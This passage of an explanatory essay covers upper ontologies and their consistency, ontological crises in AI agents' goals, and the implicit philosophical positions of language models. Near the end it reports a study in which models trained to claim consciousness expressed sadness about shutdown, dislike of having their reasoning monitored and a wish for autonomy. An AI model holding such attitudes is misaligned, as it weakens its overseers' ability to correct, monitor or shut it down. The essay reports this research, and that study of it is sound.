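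Missing facts and contradictions are ordinary engineering faults. *Inconsistency Monitoring in a Large Scientific Knowledge Base* (Chaudhri, Katragadda and colleagues, 2014) argues that every large scientific knowledge base will have both, because people change how they model a subject over the years and rarely specify everything. More work can fix these faults, but adding facts won't fix the 747 and storm failures, which come from the ontology's philosophical commitments.

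A mistake in an axiom can look like a philosophical commitment, since both lead a program to wrong verdicts. In *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies*, Álvez, Hermo and colleagues (2017) found an axiom in a version of SUMO under which any two members of the same brood were siblings. Its author had left out the word "different", so each member counted as its own sibling. Nobody defended the axiom once the testers pointed out the error. In contrast, SUMO's builders understood the consequences of the axiom separating objects from processes, and kept it after a long argument.

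### Sorting a holiday into categories

In *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes* (2018), Stevens, Lord and colleagues asked eight BFO experts to classify 46 familiar things connected with travel, such as a taxi, a country's airspace and drinking a beer. BFO's classes exclude one another, so each thing should have had only one right answer. On average, the experts chose the same class as the researchers 51% of the time. Their agreement with each other was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

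The figure probably overstates the trouble in everyday use. The researchers picked about two examples for each of 23 classes, including rarely used ones, and they tested an edition of BFO that has since been replaced. The experts did somewhat better on the classes that working ontologies use most. Some of the disagreement must come from definitions that are hard to apply rather than from things that fit no class. Stevens and colleagues, for example, think there is a correct answer to whether a layer cake is one object or an aggregate of several, though they can see why people would differ.

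For truth-checking, the size of the disagreement matters more than its cause. If one translator enters a cake as an object and another enters it as an aggregate, the same program using the same axioms can accept one translator's version of a sentence about the cake and reject the other's. If a sentence mentions two such things, the translators can disagree about either one.

### Whether the ontologies are consistent

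Explosion makes it important to know whether an ontology is consistent. Many upper ontologies are written in first-order logic, for which no method can settle this in every case. If the axioms contain a contradiction, a suitable prover will eventually find it, but the search may take too long to be practical. If they don't, the prover may run forever. The usual way to prove consistency is to find a model that makes every axiom true.

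In *Foundational ontologies meet automatic theorem provers*, Garbacz (2022) tried this on a laptop, with some use of an online collection of provers. He tested six of the seven ontologies whose builders had modelled the flower and the teacher, and left out GFO because he found no suitable file.

| Ontology | What Garbacz found |
|---|---|
| BFO | No result within the time and memory available |
| DOLCE | Consistent |
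| GUM | Consistent in its simpler versions; the fuller version had errors of syntax |
| TUpper | Inconsistent |
| UFO | Consistent, after he corrected a typing error |
| YAMATO | The reasoner could not process the file |

The contradiction in TUpper concerns time. Under one axiom, every point in time comes before some other point, but under another, a point called INF+ comes after every other point. INF+ must therefore come before some point *t*, and *t* must come before INF+, so INF+ comes before itself, which a further axiom forbids. Garbacz tested files from a public repository, which may differ from the version of TUpper that ISO has standardised.

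BFO was harder to prove consistent. Its axioms require at least 35 things to exist, and one program ran out of memory while trying arrangements of seven. Garbacz then removed the 369 axioms one at a time and tested what was left. This helped only when he removed the axiom that every universal has an instance at some time. The prover Vampire then showed in less than a second that the rest were consistent. Since that axiom is central to BFO's realism, he joked that "realism is computationally expensive". That difficulty is not evidence against the axiom. Its cause is also unclear, because the provers still failed when he replaced the axiom with the much weaker claim that *some* universal has an instance.

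Even so, BFO is very probably consistent. Its developers proved the consistency of the 2020 edition using a model that is available on the Basic Formal Ontology website. Checking an existing model is far easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

Nobody has found such a model for the whole of SUMO, which has about 80,000 hand-written statements. Pease and Schulz, in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, report that SUMO's developers find a few contradictions each year as provers improve. To find one, they generated 45,387 smaller sets of axioms and ran the theorem prover Vampire on each, which took over a day in total. The proof took 120 steps. In outline, SUMO had an axiom that anything located in an air stream is a gas. Other axioms implied that some physical thing was in the air stream of a storm, and nothing ruled out that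 this thing was the United Nations, which is an organisation and can't be a gas.

The author mistakenly wrote "located in" instead of "part of", since a bird can be in an air stream without being a gas. Pease and Schulz say that people used SUMO productively while such contradictions remained undiscovered. This is plausible, because most proofs use only a few axioms and none of the contradictory ones. Their method for telling good proofs from worthless ones would also help a truth-checking program. If a prover finds a contradiction that does not involve the submitted sentence, the fault is in the knowledge base, and the program should return no verdict on the sentence.

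A proof that an ontology is consistent does not show that it is true. The model that Garbacz obtained for UFO satisfies every axiom but contains exactly one thing, so it hardly resembles our world. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*, warn that provers often work on a translation, which can be consistent without being faithful to the original. Endurantists and perdurantists can both write consistent axioms, so no prover can show which view is right.

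### One axiom behind a thousand verdicts

Contested axioms also differ from ordinary mistakes in how their errors are distributed. Suppose a program gives 1,000 verdicts, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from 20, is

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4.

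Most batches would have between about 11 and 29 errors.

If all 1,000 verdicts instead depend on one axiom that has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is still 20. But there is a 98% chance of no errors and a 2% chance of 1,000, so the standard deviation is 140. The two programs have the same average error rate, so that figure alone cannot distinguish them.

The usual remedies work only for independent errors. If three programs each have a 2% chance of error and vote on each statement, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time when their errors are independent. If all three use the same axiom, voting leaves the chance of error at 2%. If the axiom is wrong, any verdict an inspector looks at will be wrong, so one spot check would expose the problem, provided that the inspector can recognise the error. An inspector can compare a birth date with a certificate, but can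 compare a verdict about temporal parts only with their own opinion.

The calculation assumes that every verdict depends on the axiom, that a false axiom makes every such verdict wrong, and that the disputed question has an answer. The first assumption is usually too strong. If only 50 of the 1,000 verdicts depend on the axiom and the others err independently, the program will make about 19 errors if the axiom is true and about 69 if it is false. The 2% figure is also invented, and it understates the doubt about the axiom. When experts divide almost evenly, as philosophers do over whether numbers exist, a builder who picks a side can't reasonably claim to be 98% certain.

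Shared errors occur in practice. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues drew 48,600 sets of axioms from a 2010 release of SUMO, and a prover found contradictions in 653 of them. The same axiom appeared in every contradiction. Its author had tried to define the union of two classes, but had used the relation for instances instead of the relation for members. When Schulz and colleagues removed the axiom, they found no more contradictions. A shared error has the advantage that one repair corrects everything that depended on it. But somebody first has to decide that a contested axiom needs repair, and a program with a fixed ontology can't make that decision.

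### Goals written in an ontology

Suppose a gallery owner tells a robot to preserve a clay statue, and the robot's program represents the goal as keeping a certain thing in existence. Under BFO's axioms, as OntoCommons lists them, the statue and the clay are one thing. If the robot squashes the statue while the clay is soft, the lump survives, so the robot has met its goal. Under DOLCE's axioms, the statue no longer exists, so the robot has failed. A careful programmer would have included the statue's shape in the goal, but only after noticing that the ontology made this necessary.

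The robot's ontology stays the same in that example. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens when an agent replaces its ontology with a better one. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum mechanics, its new model may not include atoms as basic objects, or at all, so the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

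Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever theory the agent adopts. De Blanc rejects this because people want the room to be warm, and an agent whose goal is a thermometer reading could heat only the thermometer. He looks for a way to carry the original goal over to the agent's new theory.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a table Tˣ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the chance of each reading in each state. The agent's goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state of the old model.

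De Blanc wants a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's. Given a new state, φ supplies probabilities for the old states it might correspond to, and the new state's utility is the average of their utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r), summed over the old states r.

The map should depend only on how the two models work and not on what anyone has named their states. To find it, he introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new, and requires that each model can stand in for the other. An agent should be able to take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly:

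φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ,

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should lead the agent to expect similar sensor readings. De Blanc adds up all the mismatches and has a program adjust the two maps until the total stops falling.

He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are really five places. The best result from ten runs matched them as follows:

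| Place in the five-place corridor | Counterpart in the four-place corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end keeps a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, which is what most people would want. The result is less obvious if the goal had been to stand at the third of the four places. The map would then give the fourth of the five places a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That seems reasonable, but somebody who had meant "two steps from the left end" would have wanted the middle.

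De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths or an agent whose sensors change. The search also returns its best map even when the old goal corresponds to nothing. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the example of an agent told to find the sister of someone who has no sister. The best map might lead it to look for a cousin instead. An agent could treat a large remaining mismatch as a warning and ask for help, but the corridor example doesn't show how large a mismatch is too large.

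### A machine that makes diamonds

People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, call the wider problem *ontology identification*. Ontology identification means keeping an agent's goal attached to the same things in the world while its way of representing the world changes. *Ontology identification*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the example of making as much diamond as possible. This goal looks easy to define, since diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

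The page starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could predict its sensor readings. AIXI can't simply maximise diamond, because a program that predicts webcam readings may represent diamonds in any way, or not at all, and nobody has a general method for finding them inside it.

Suppose the programmers fix the agent's ontology so that every hypothesis it considers must describe a universe of classical atoms. They can then write code that measures diamond by counting carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The real universe is quantum-mechanical, so none of the agent's hypotheses is true. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in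 the imagined universe outside that computer. No one can say what it would do, but there is little reason to expect it to make diamonds.

This agent is an extreme case of a fixed ontology. Its predictions can remain excellent because the imaginary computer reproduces every observation, so testing them would not expose the fault in its goal. According to the page, knowing about quantum mechanics today helps only if there is nothing more fundamental to discover.

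A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. But carbon-14 also has six protons, with two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. The goal includes nothing about neutrons, so whoever extends it has to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. LessWrong compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter. Someone who valued "people" and then learned that minds depend on brain regions that chimpanzees partly share would have to decide which of those regions matter, even if the biology were perfectly clear.

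An agent would probably meet such problems long before it discovered new physics. Practical agents need models at several levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that these levels do not match perfectly and may contradict each other. If an agent just found a more efficient way to represent an aeroplane, a goal about the aeroplane could stop referring to it. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is several problems, some much easier than others. A goal may survive the discovery that a familiar object has smaller parts, but it may not survive a new theory that shares few concepts with the old one.

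### Anchoring values to the first ontology

One solution, proposed in a 2016 online discussion, is to anchor an agent's values permanently to its first ontology. The agent could build any model to predict events, but it could assign value only in terms of the concepts it started with, so it would still care about humans after learning to describe them as collections of cells. A milder version would let the agent move its values to a new ontology once it found a translation under which both ontologies gave the same answers to questions of value. Until then, it would keep its values in the original ontology.

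The proposal has some appeal because people do something similar. Hardly anyone stops loving their children after learning that children are made of atoms. An agent also doesn't have to discard the concept "human" just because it has found a more fundamental one.

The diamond-maker is an inexact example of what can go wrong, because its programmers fixed the ontology for predictions as well as for values. An anchored agent could believe in quantum mechanics, but it would still face the translation problem, since it would have to work out which quantum states contain "carbon atoms" in the original sense before it could value anything. If it uses only the strict original definition, under which atoms are basic objects, it may conclude that nothing has any value.

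The milder version depends on what counts as giving the same answers. One translation of "carbon" might include every nucleus with six protons, while another might also require six neutrons. Both could pass the test because they agree about every diamond made of ordinary carbon, but they disagree about carbon-14. The agent could ask its programmers, but LessWrong's page points out that the concept "programmer" also belongs to the old ontology, so a badly confused agent might not know whom to ask.

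Anchoring would also preserve any mistakes in the original ontology. If its builders had classified crabs as things without feelings, the agent could later learn everything about crabs and still give their pain no weight. This may not matter much for an agent with a narrow task, such as running a warehouse. But an anchored agent with wide powers could become very good at prediction and keep poor values, so de Blanc's remark that an agent with a fixed ontology "is not a very powerful agent" gives little reassurance.

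The Arbital page *Rescuing the utility function* recommends a different default, in which an agent looks for the nearest counterpart of each thing it valued instead of insisting on the original definition. A new theory of what people are made of should normally leave what we care about in place, just as a new theory of astronomy still has to account for the sunrise. This aim is sensible, but the agent still has to find the counterparts.

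*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* questions an assumption behind the problem, that an agent's preferences must be about complete physical states of the universe. If an agent can value "the room is warm" directly, a change in its theory of fundamental physics need not disturb the goal. The concepts of a room and warmth still have to keep their meaning as the agent learns more, but they have already survived several revolutions in physics.

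### When concepts carry over

All these proposals would be easier to carry out if different models tended to contain the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves under what conditions one agent can be sure that its concepts can be expressed in terms of another's. The paper treats a concept as a *latent variable*, a quantity, such as the temperature of a gas, that a model uses to explain observations.

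Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must account for everything that links X₁ to X₂, so that an agent who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*. Alice's latent also has *redundancy* if she can work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*.

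They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whatever model Bob uses. Anything Alice can work out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is information that X₁ and X₂ share. Everything they share passes through Bob's latent, so his latent must contain that information too. The converse also holds, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so a translation is guaranteed only if Alice's latent can be worked out from each alone.

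Temperature is a good example. When the gas in a closed container has settled, measuring either of two well-separated portions reveals the temperature of both. Once we know the temperature, knowing the exact positions of the molecules in one portion gives us practically no information about those in the other. If de Blanc's agent replaces classical physics with a theory that explains the same measurements, it should therefore still be able to express temperature in the new theory and keep its goal.

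The result also holds approximately, which matters because real cases are rarely exact. Suppose Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches will give the same answer. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

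The theorem applies only when the agents agree about the predictions and about how to divide the observations, and many sets of observations have no natural latent. Even where one exists, the agents have to find out which of their words or internal states correspond to it.

Redundancy is the important condition for contested philosophy. No observation reveals whether Lenat had temporal parts, so nobody can work out the answer from X₁ alone. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a translation for such a concept. A translation may still exist. People found one between a year-long piece of Lenat and a year of his life, but they had to do it by thinking about what each side meant.

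Experiments on neural networks give some reason for optimism about ordinary concepts. Wentworth and Lorell cite work from 2024 suggesting that different networks largely converge on common internal representations. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of research on those representations, describes methods that learn a shared space through which different models can exchange information without being altered. These methods make translation between existing systems look feasible, but two models could successfully exchange information about diamonds and still classify carbon-14 differently.

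Cappelen and Dever (2024) suggest in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that some of an AI system's concepts may have no human counterpart. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data to find out why people in a town are dying younger. It identifies a cause that we have no word for. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires both the AI and the people to have a model that explains the observations, and the people in this example have none.

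Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways for people to deal with a system's concept that they lack. In *bridging*, they use their own concept that does the most similar job, as when they report somebody's "ouch" by saying the person is in pain. In *integration*, they adopt the system's concept and give it a name. A truth-checking program that can't revise its ontology can only bridge. If the nearest category to the unknown cause is "disease", and the ontology has an axiom that every disease is in some organism, the program will reject a true report that the cause was in the weather.

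## Unstated philosophical positions in language models

A language model's sentences have ontological commitments, even though its developers don't write it a list of categories or axioms. They train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then adjust its behaviour in *post-training* by demonstrating or rewarding the answers they want. They sometimes train it to take one side of a disputed question.

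These commitments arise in different ways. BFO's builders wrote down its axiom that continuants have no temporal parts, so anyone can look it up. If a chatbot writes that a glacier is an object and not an event, the sentence implies a position that nobody chose. A developer who trains a chatbot to deny that it is conscious has chosen a position, but that position exists only as a pattern in billions of parameters.

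### The categories in ChatGPT's answers

Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, worked out an upper ontology from the answers of ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. In the spirit of Quine's test, they looked for the kinds of things whose existence the text logically entails. They did not think that ChatGPT had an ontology of its own, any more than a parrot trained to say "There are possible worlds!" believes in possible worlds.

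When Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT for its most general categories, it listed categories from the philosophical literature that its other answers didn't use. So they asked questions like "What is the difference between a monkey and a hammer?" instead. ChatGPT answered that one is a living organism and the other an inanimate object, categories that were not in the question. They followed up with doubtful cases, such as whether shadows are inanimate objects, and varied the wording. They kept only the categories that appeared consistently.

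The resulting ontology divides most things into concrete things, which are objects or occurrences, and abstract things, which include concepts, values, characteristics and processes. It classes a kickflip as a concrete action but a skateboard ride as an abstract process. SUMO treats processes as physical, so a program using SUMO would reject the statement that a skateboard ride is abstract. BFO has no category for abstract things, and Köhler and Neuhaus concluded that no simple alignment with BFO was possible.

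They called ChatGPT's ontology endurantist because its answers separated objects from occurrences, and a person from that person's life. This test, which they took from the Construction Innovation Hub's survey, is as weak here as it was for GFO, because distinguishing Lenat from his life leaves open whether Lenat has temporal parts.

Some of ChatGPT's answers to identical questions changed from one conversation to the next. It classed a shadow as a concrete entity, and litter as an artefact, in some conversations but not others. It classed a glacier as an object in one conversation and an occurrence in another, but never as both at once. Köhler and Neuhaus also asked whether the late actor Kirk Douglas exists, given that he is Michael Douglas's father. ChatGPT answered that he does, then that he no longer does, which mixes eternalism with presentism.

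Köhler and Neuhaus attributed the reversals to chance, since ChatGPT picks its words partly at random. They considered another explanation for the reversal about the shadow, that "entity" meant anything at all in one answer and only physical objects in the other, but dismissed it as reading intentions into the text. Both explanations could be right, because chance may determine which sense of a word an answer starts with, and the rest of the answer then follows from that sense. Most answers were stable, but anyone using such a model to extend an ontology would have to ask each question in several ways.

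### Trees and persons

In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) examined what models take for granted. They asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then added that the user was from Iran, then asked in Persian. The pictures showed a single trunk under a symmetrical half-circle of branches, with no visible roots. To illustrate how a premise about what exists can change what a picture includes, they began another prompt with the statement that everything in the world is connected. Someone with that premise might picture a tree as part of a network of roots and fungi that exchange water and nutrients.

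However, a picture is weak evidence of a commitment, because people often leave things out of pictures without denying that they exist. Most photographs of trees, for example, also leave out the roots.

Haghighi and colleagues developed 14 questions in conversation with GPT-3.5, then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard each question once. The questions included "What is an ontology?", "What is a human?" and which ontologies would reject the chatbot's definition of a human. Bard and GPT-4 offered several definitions, such as a biological and a cultural one, but all four chatbots started from a human as a separate biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only when told to consider non-Western ontologies. The chatbots also tended to name Western schools of thought individually but group others under labels such as "Indigenous ontologies".

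Haghighi and colleagues infer that the training data contains other views, but that these appear only when a user asks for them, so adding more varied text may not change the default. That is plausible, and it makes the problem milder than with a hand-written ontology, which can't produce a view it doesn't include.

They present the exercise as a way to raise questions, not as an audit. One answer to each question can't show how often a chatbot gives that answer, and the shadow case suggests that a second answer might have been the opposite. Agreement among four chatbots is somewhat better evidence, but the four were not independent because Copilot ran on GPT-4. Several questions also asked the chatbots to describe their own assumptions, the kind of question that had misled Köhler and Neuhaus.

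### Surveys of newer models

A more recent paper, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a survey of 42 questions about human nature, knowledge, morality and reality. Each model took the survey ten times. None of the questions were about statues or temporal parts, but many are just as contested.

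The models agreed on about half of the 119 positions the questions offered. A position counted as agreed if every model chose it every time or no model ever did, so including options that hardly anyone would choose raises the level of agreement. The models disagreed most about collectivism, mechanistic explanation, tradition as a source of knowledge, magical action and whether morality has a transcendent source. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both Chinese, endorsed collectivism.

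A one-line instruction changed some answers. Telling the models "You are a philosopher" moved them towards the view that reality is spiritual, and telling them "You are a tax accountant" moved them towards hierarchical authority. A 171-word text about mindfulness and boundless care shifted more than half of the positions, and several models became more likely to endorse determinism and a conscious nature. Since these shifts matched the outlook of the text, the models may have been adopting the role it suggested.

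Lopez-Sola and colleagues also used a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, where "alive" means animate and intentional rather than mechanical and indifferent. On average, the eight models scored below a sample of 5,171 people on all four. To find out why, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The model initially scored within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive", but scored significantly lower on all three after post-training.

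They conclude that post-training makes models bleaker. But a model without post-training only continues text, so it probably fills in a questionnaire as a typical respondent would. On this reading, post-training gave the model a default view of the world more than it changed an existing one.

For *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had a language model impersonate each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and respond to 30 statements, such as "Electrons are (at least) as real as toe-nails and volcanoes." On average, the model's answers were close to those of the people it impersonated, though they leaned slightly less toward scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is. They were also more consistent from one statement to another than the people's answers. So a model can give coherent philosophical answers when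 told whose view to give. The experiment doesn't show which view it gives otherwise.

### A political lean from training on facts

Language models often lean left politically. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) asked whether training for truthfulness contributes to this. They studied *reward models*, programs that score text so that developers can train a language model towards higher-scoring answers. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, covering everyday facts, science, facts from Wikipedia and common misconceptions, and ran each of the 12 combinations five times.

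They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one from the left and one from the right on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The reward models' political lean depended on the topic. Adding the overall estimate to each topic's estimate gives left-leaning statements about labour unions an advantage of 0.050 + 0.182 = 0.232 on the models' scale. Right-leaning statements had an advantage of 0.201 − 0.050 = 0.151 on the death penalty and a slight advantage on taxes.

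One possible explanation is that the training data contained political content. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. Another is that the reward models may have picked up on style. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. To test this, they trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. Its results resembled those of the reward models on the collection of everyday facts, which other language models had written, but there was no clear relationship on the other three collections.

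The political statements themselves are another possible cause, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides and may have made one sound more factual. On some topics, one side may also be closer to the truth. For example, a reward model trained on science should score a statement higher if it accepts the evidence for climate change. This explanation is harder to defend on the topic of labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values.

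Whatever the cause, models trained on facts that almost nobody disputes also leaned to one side on contested questions. By contrast, adding the boiling point of water to a hand-written ontology such as Cyc doesn't change its conclusions about labour unions unless an axiom connects the two.

### Training a model to deny or claim consciousness

Some developers train chatbots not to claim feelings or consciousness, partly because such claims can feed a vulnerable user's delusions. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training also affects a model's statements about other minds. They asked three small models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3 family, to rate from 0 to 10 the extent to which various things have minds.

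The researchers rated each model in its ordinary state and after two changes to its internal activity. One change suppressed the signal associated with refusing harmful requests, as a rough substitute for a model without safety training. The other pushed the model towards affirming that it is conscious. Five hundred Americans had answered the same questions, except the ones about humans.

| What was rated | Ordinary model | Refusal signal suppressed | Pushed towards claiming consciousness | People |
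|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Oceans and other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

The ordinary models gave animals much lower ratings than people did, which Kim and colleagues see as a side effect of training models not to attribute minds to themselves. When the researchers suppressed the refusal signal, the models' score for belief in God also rose, from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale. Their ability to reason about what other people think did not change significantly.

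The word "restores" in the title fits only some of these results. The ordinary models already agreed with people about chatbots, oceans and technology, and both changes moved them away from human opinion. A model pushed towards claiming consciousness rated everything at about 7, which looks more like a general rise in ratings than a recovery of human opinion. The title better fits the separate questions on religion, values and well-being. When asked whether there is life after death, scored from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), the push moved the average answer from −0.73 to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61.

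Suppressing a signal in a finished model is also different from leaving out safety training. The suppression might make the model more likely to agree with whatever it is asked. The nearly unchanged ratings for humans are evidence against this, though they were already high and had less room to rise. Kim and colleagues say they have not established whether the denial of consciousness causes the other shifts.

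The size of the effects is also unsettled. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), an earlier report by the same team on the same three models, estimated the shift in belief in God at 2.94, while the later report found a rise of 0.23. If both figures use the six-point scale, the result depends heavily on details of the method.

James Chua, Jan Betley, Samuel Marks and Owain Evans trained models on text that claimed consciousness. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a wish for autonomy and lasting memory. The training text did not explicitly contain any of these attitudes. The effect was largest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. The models remained cooperative on practical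 tasks.

A likely explanation is that the models had learned from human writing which attitudes go together. In fiction and in life, someone who says "I am conscious" usually doesn't want to die. Training a model to say it is conscious would then also bring out the other attitudes such a character usually has, whether or not they follow logically from the claim.

Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded five small models for answering questions about feelings, death and independence as a person might, and trained copies with the reward reversed. They ran each version five times. The human-like versions scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower than the reversed versions on a test of common misconceptions, but gave the correct answer slightly more often on a test where users hinted at answers, some of them wrong.

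The lower truthfulness scores don't show that claiming feelings makes a model less truthful. The comparison is between two altered versions, so the reversed training could just as easily have raised one score as the human-like training lowered the other. For most models, the researchers also deliberately chose human-like versions that had changed more from the original, and larger changes tend to reduce accuracy by themselves.

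### Inspecting and correcting a learned position

It is easier to find out what a written ontology assumes than what a language model assumes. *Constraining ontology mappings using metaphysical choices* (2026) describes how engineers can use the stated commitments of two ontologies to guide and check a translation between them. Its example is BFO and IES, a BORO-based ontology that treats objects as four-dimensional. Engineers can see where the two differ before they translate anything. Köhler and Neuhaus had to infer ChatGPT's commitments from conversations, and published the transcripts so that others could check their inferences.

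Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) asked several open models many questions about whether they are sentient, and the models said no. It then applied *truth-classifiers*, programs trained to tell from that activity whether a model represents a statement as true, and found no sign that the models were lying.

This is evidence that the denials were sincere, in whatever sense a model can be sincere, but much weaker evidence that they were correct, because post-training can change a model's internal activity along with its answers. Kim and colleagues found that post-training Llama 3 made its internal representation of attributing minds more opposed to its representation of safe behaviour. A denial learned in post-training might therefore pass the classifiers whether or not it was true. Fulay and colleagues add that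 such classifiers have proved sensitive in tests to changes as simple as adding "not".

A sincere answer may also change with the prompt. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found in *LLMs Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* that Gemini, GPT and Claude models described subjective experiences when directed to attend to their own processing, but almost always denied having any under control prompts. It is not obvious which prompt reveals a model's real position on its own consciousness.

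A learned position is also harder to correct. If BFO's developers changed their minds about temporal parts, they could rewrite the axiom and run a reasoner to see what else changed. A developer who wants a model to rate animals' minds higher has to retrain it or alter its internal activity, then check whether its other answers changed, including those to seemingly unrelated questions.

A language model does, however, handle the cases that break a hand-written ontology far better. It can use "contains" in one sense for a bottle and another for wine without anyone defining two relations, and a user can ask it for the best case against its first answer. It can describe both the endurantist and the perdurantist account of Lenat, whereas BFO allows only one. But its answer to the same question can change from one day to the next, which is a problem for people who want to use its answers as a reference.

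Developers often seek that stability by adding fixed rules around a model. Haghighi and colleagues examined one such system, a simulated town where a language model controls 25 characters. The program ranks each character's memories by how recent, relevant and important they are, but it scores importance only for events from waking hours, so a dream can't count as important. It also stores a short description of each character that never changes. If a user sets fire to the stove of a character called Isabella, she may react, but her description will stay the same even if the fire should have changed her life.

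Adding a fixed truth-checker to a language model would have a similar effect. The checker would stop the answer about glaciers from varying between conversations, but it would enforce its axioms even where the model could explain why some philosophers reject them.

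## How a contested position becomes locked in

A position is *locked in* when it persists because changing it has become very difficult or impossible, whatever the reasons against it. A developer who adds a fixed truth-checker to a language model can remove it the next day, but ten years later hospitals may keep their records in its categories, other programs may depend on its verdicts, and removing it may cost more than anyone will pay.

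Under one definition collected in *What is lock-in*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The multiplication table meets that definition, but it lasts because nobody has found anything wrong with it. To distinguish lock-in from ordinary stability, one has to ask what would happen if good reasons against the position turned up.

People usually notice when a brittle program fails, as a forecaster would if it rejected a true report about a storm, but a locked-in position may never appear to fail. Every measurement of Lenat fits both BFO and Cyc's 1990 design, so a program could reject claims about his temporal parts indefinitely without contradicting any measurement. Engineers will probably repair a false axiom if it causes embarrassing failures, but they may leave an equally false one that causes none.

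The argument that truth-checking against a fixed ontology leads to lock-in has four premises:

1. The system judges proposed revisions by its present ontology.
2. Nobody can state, in that ontology, evidence that needs a category it lacks.
3. People and other systems come to rely on the system's verdicts.
4. The more they rely on it, the more it costs to replace.

If all four conditions hold, the system can't correct a mistake in its own categories, and people outside the system have less and less reason to correct it.

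### Judging a revision by the old ontology

A consistency test alone would not protect an ontology from revision. Removing an axiom from a consistent set never makes the set inconsistent, so a reasoner would not flag an inconsistency if BFO's ban on temporal parts were dropped. The program needs another way to score revisions, and the choice of score can begin to lock in a contested position.

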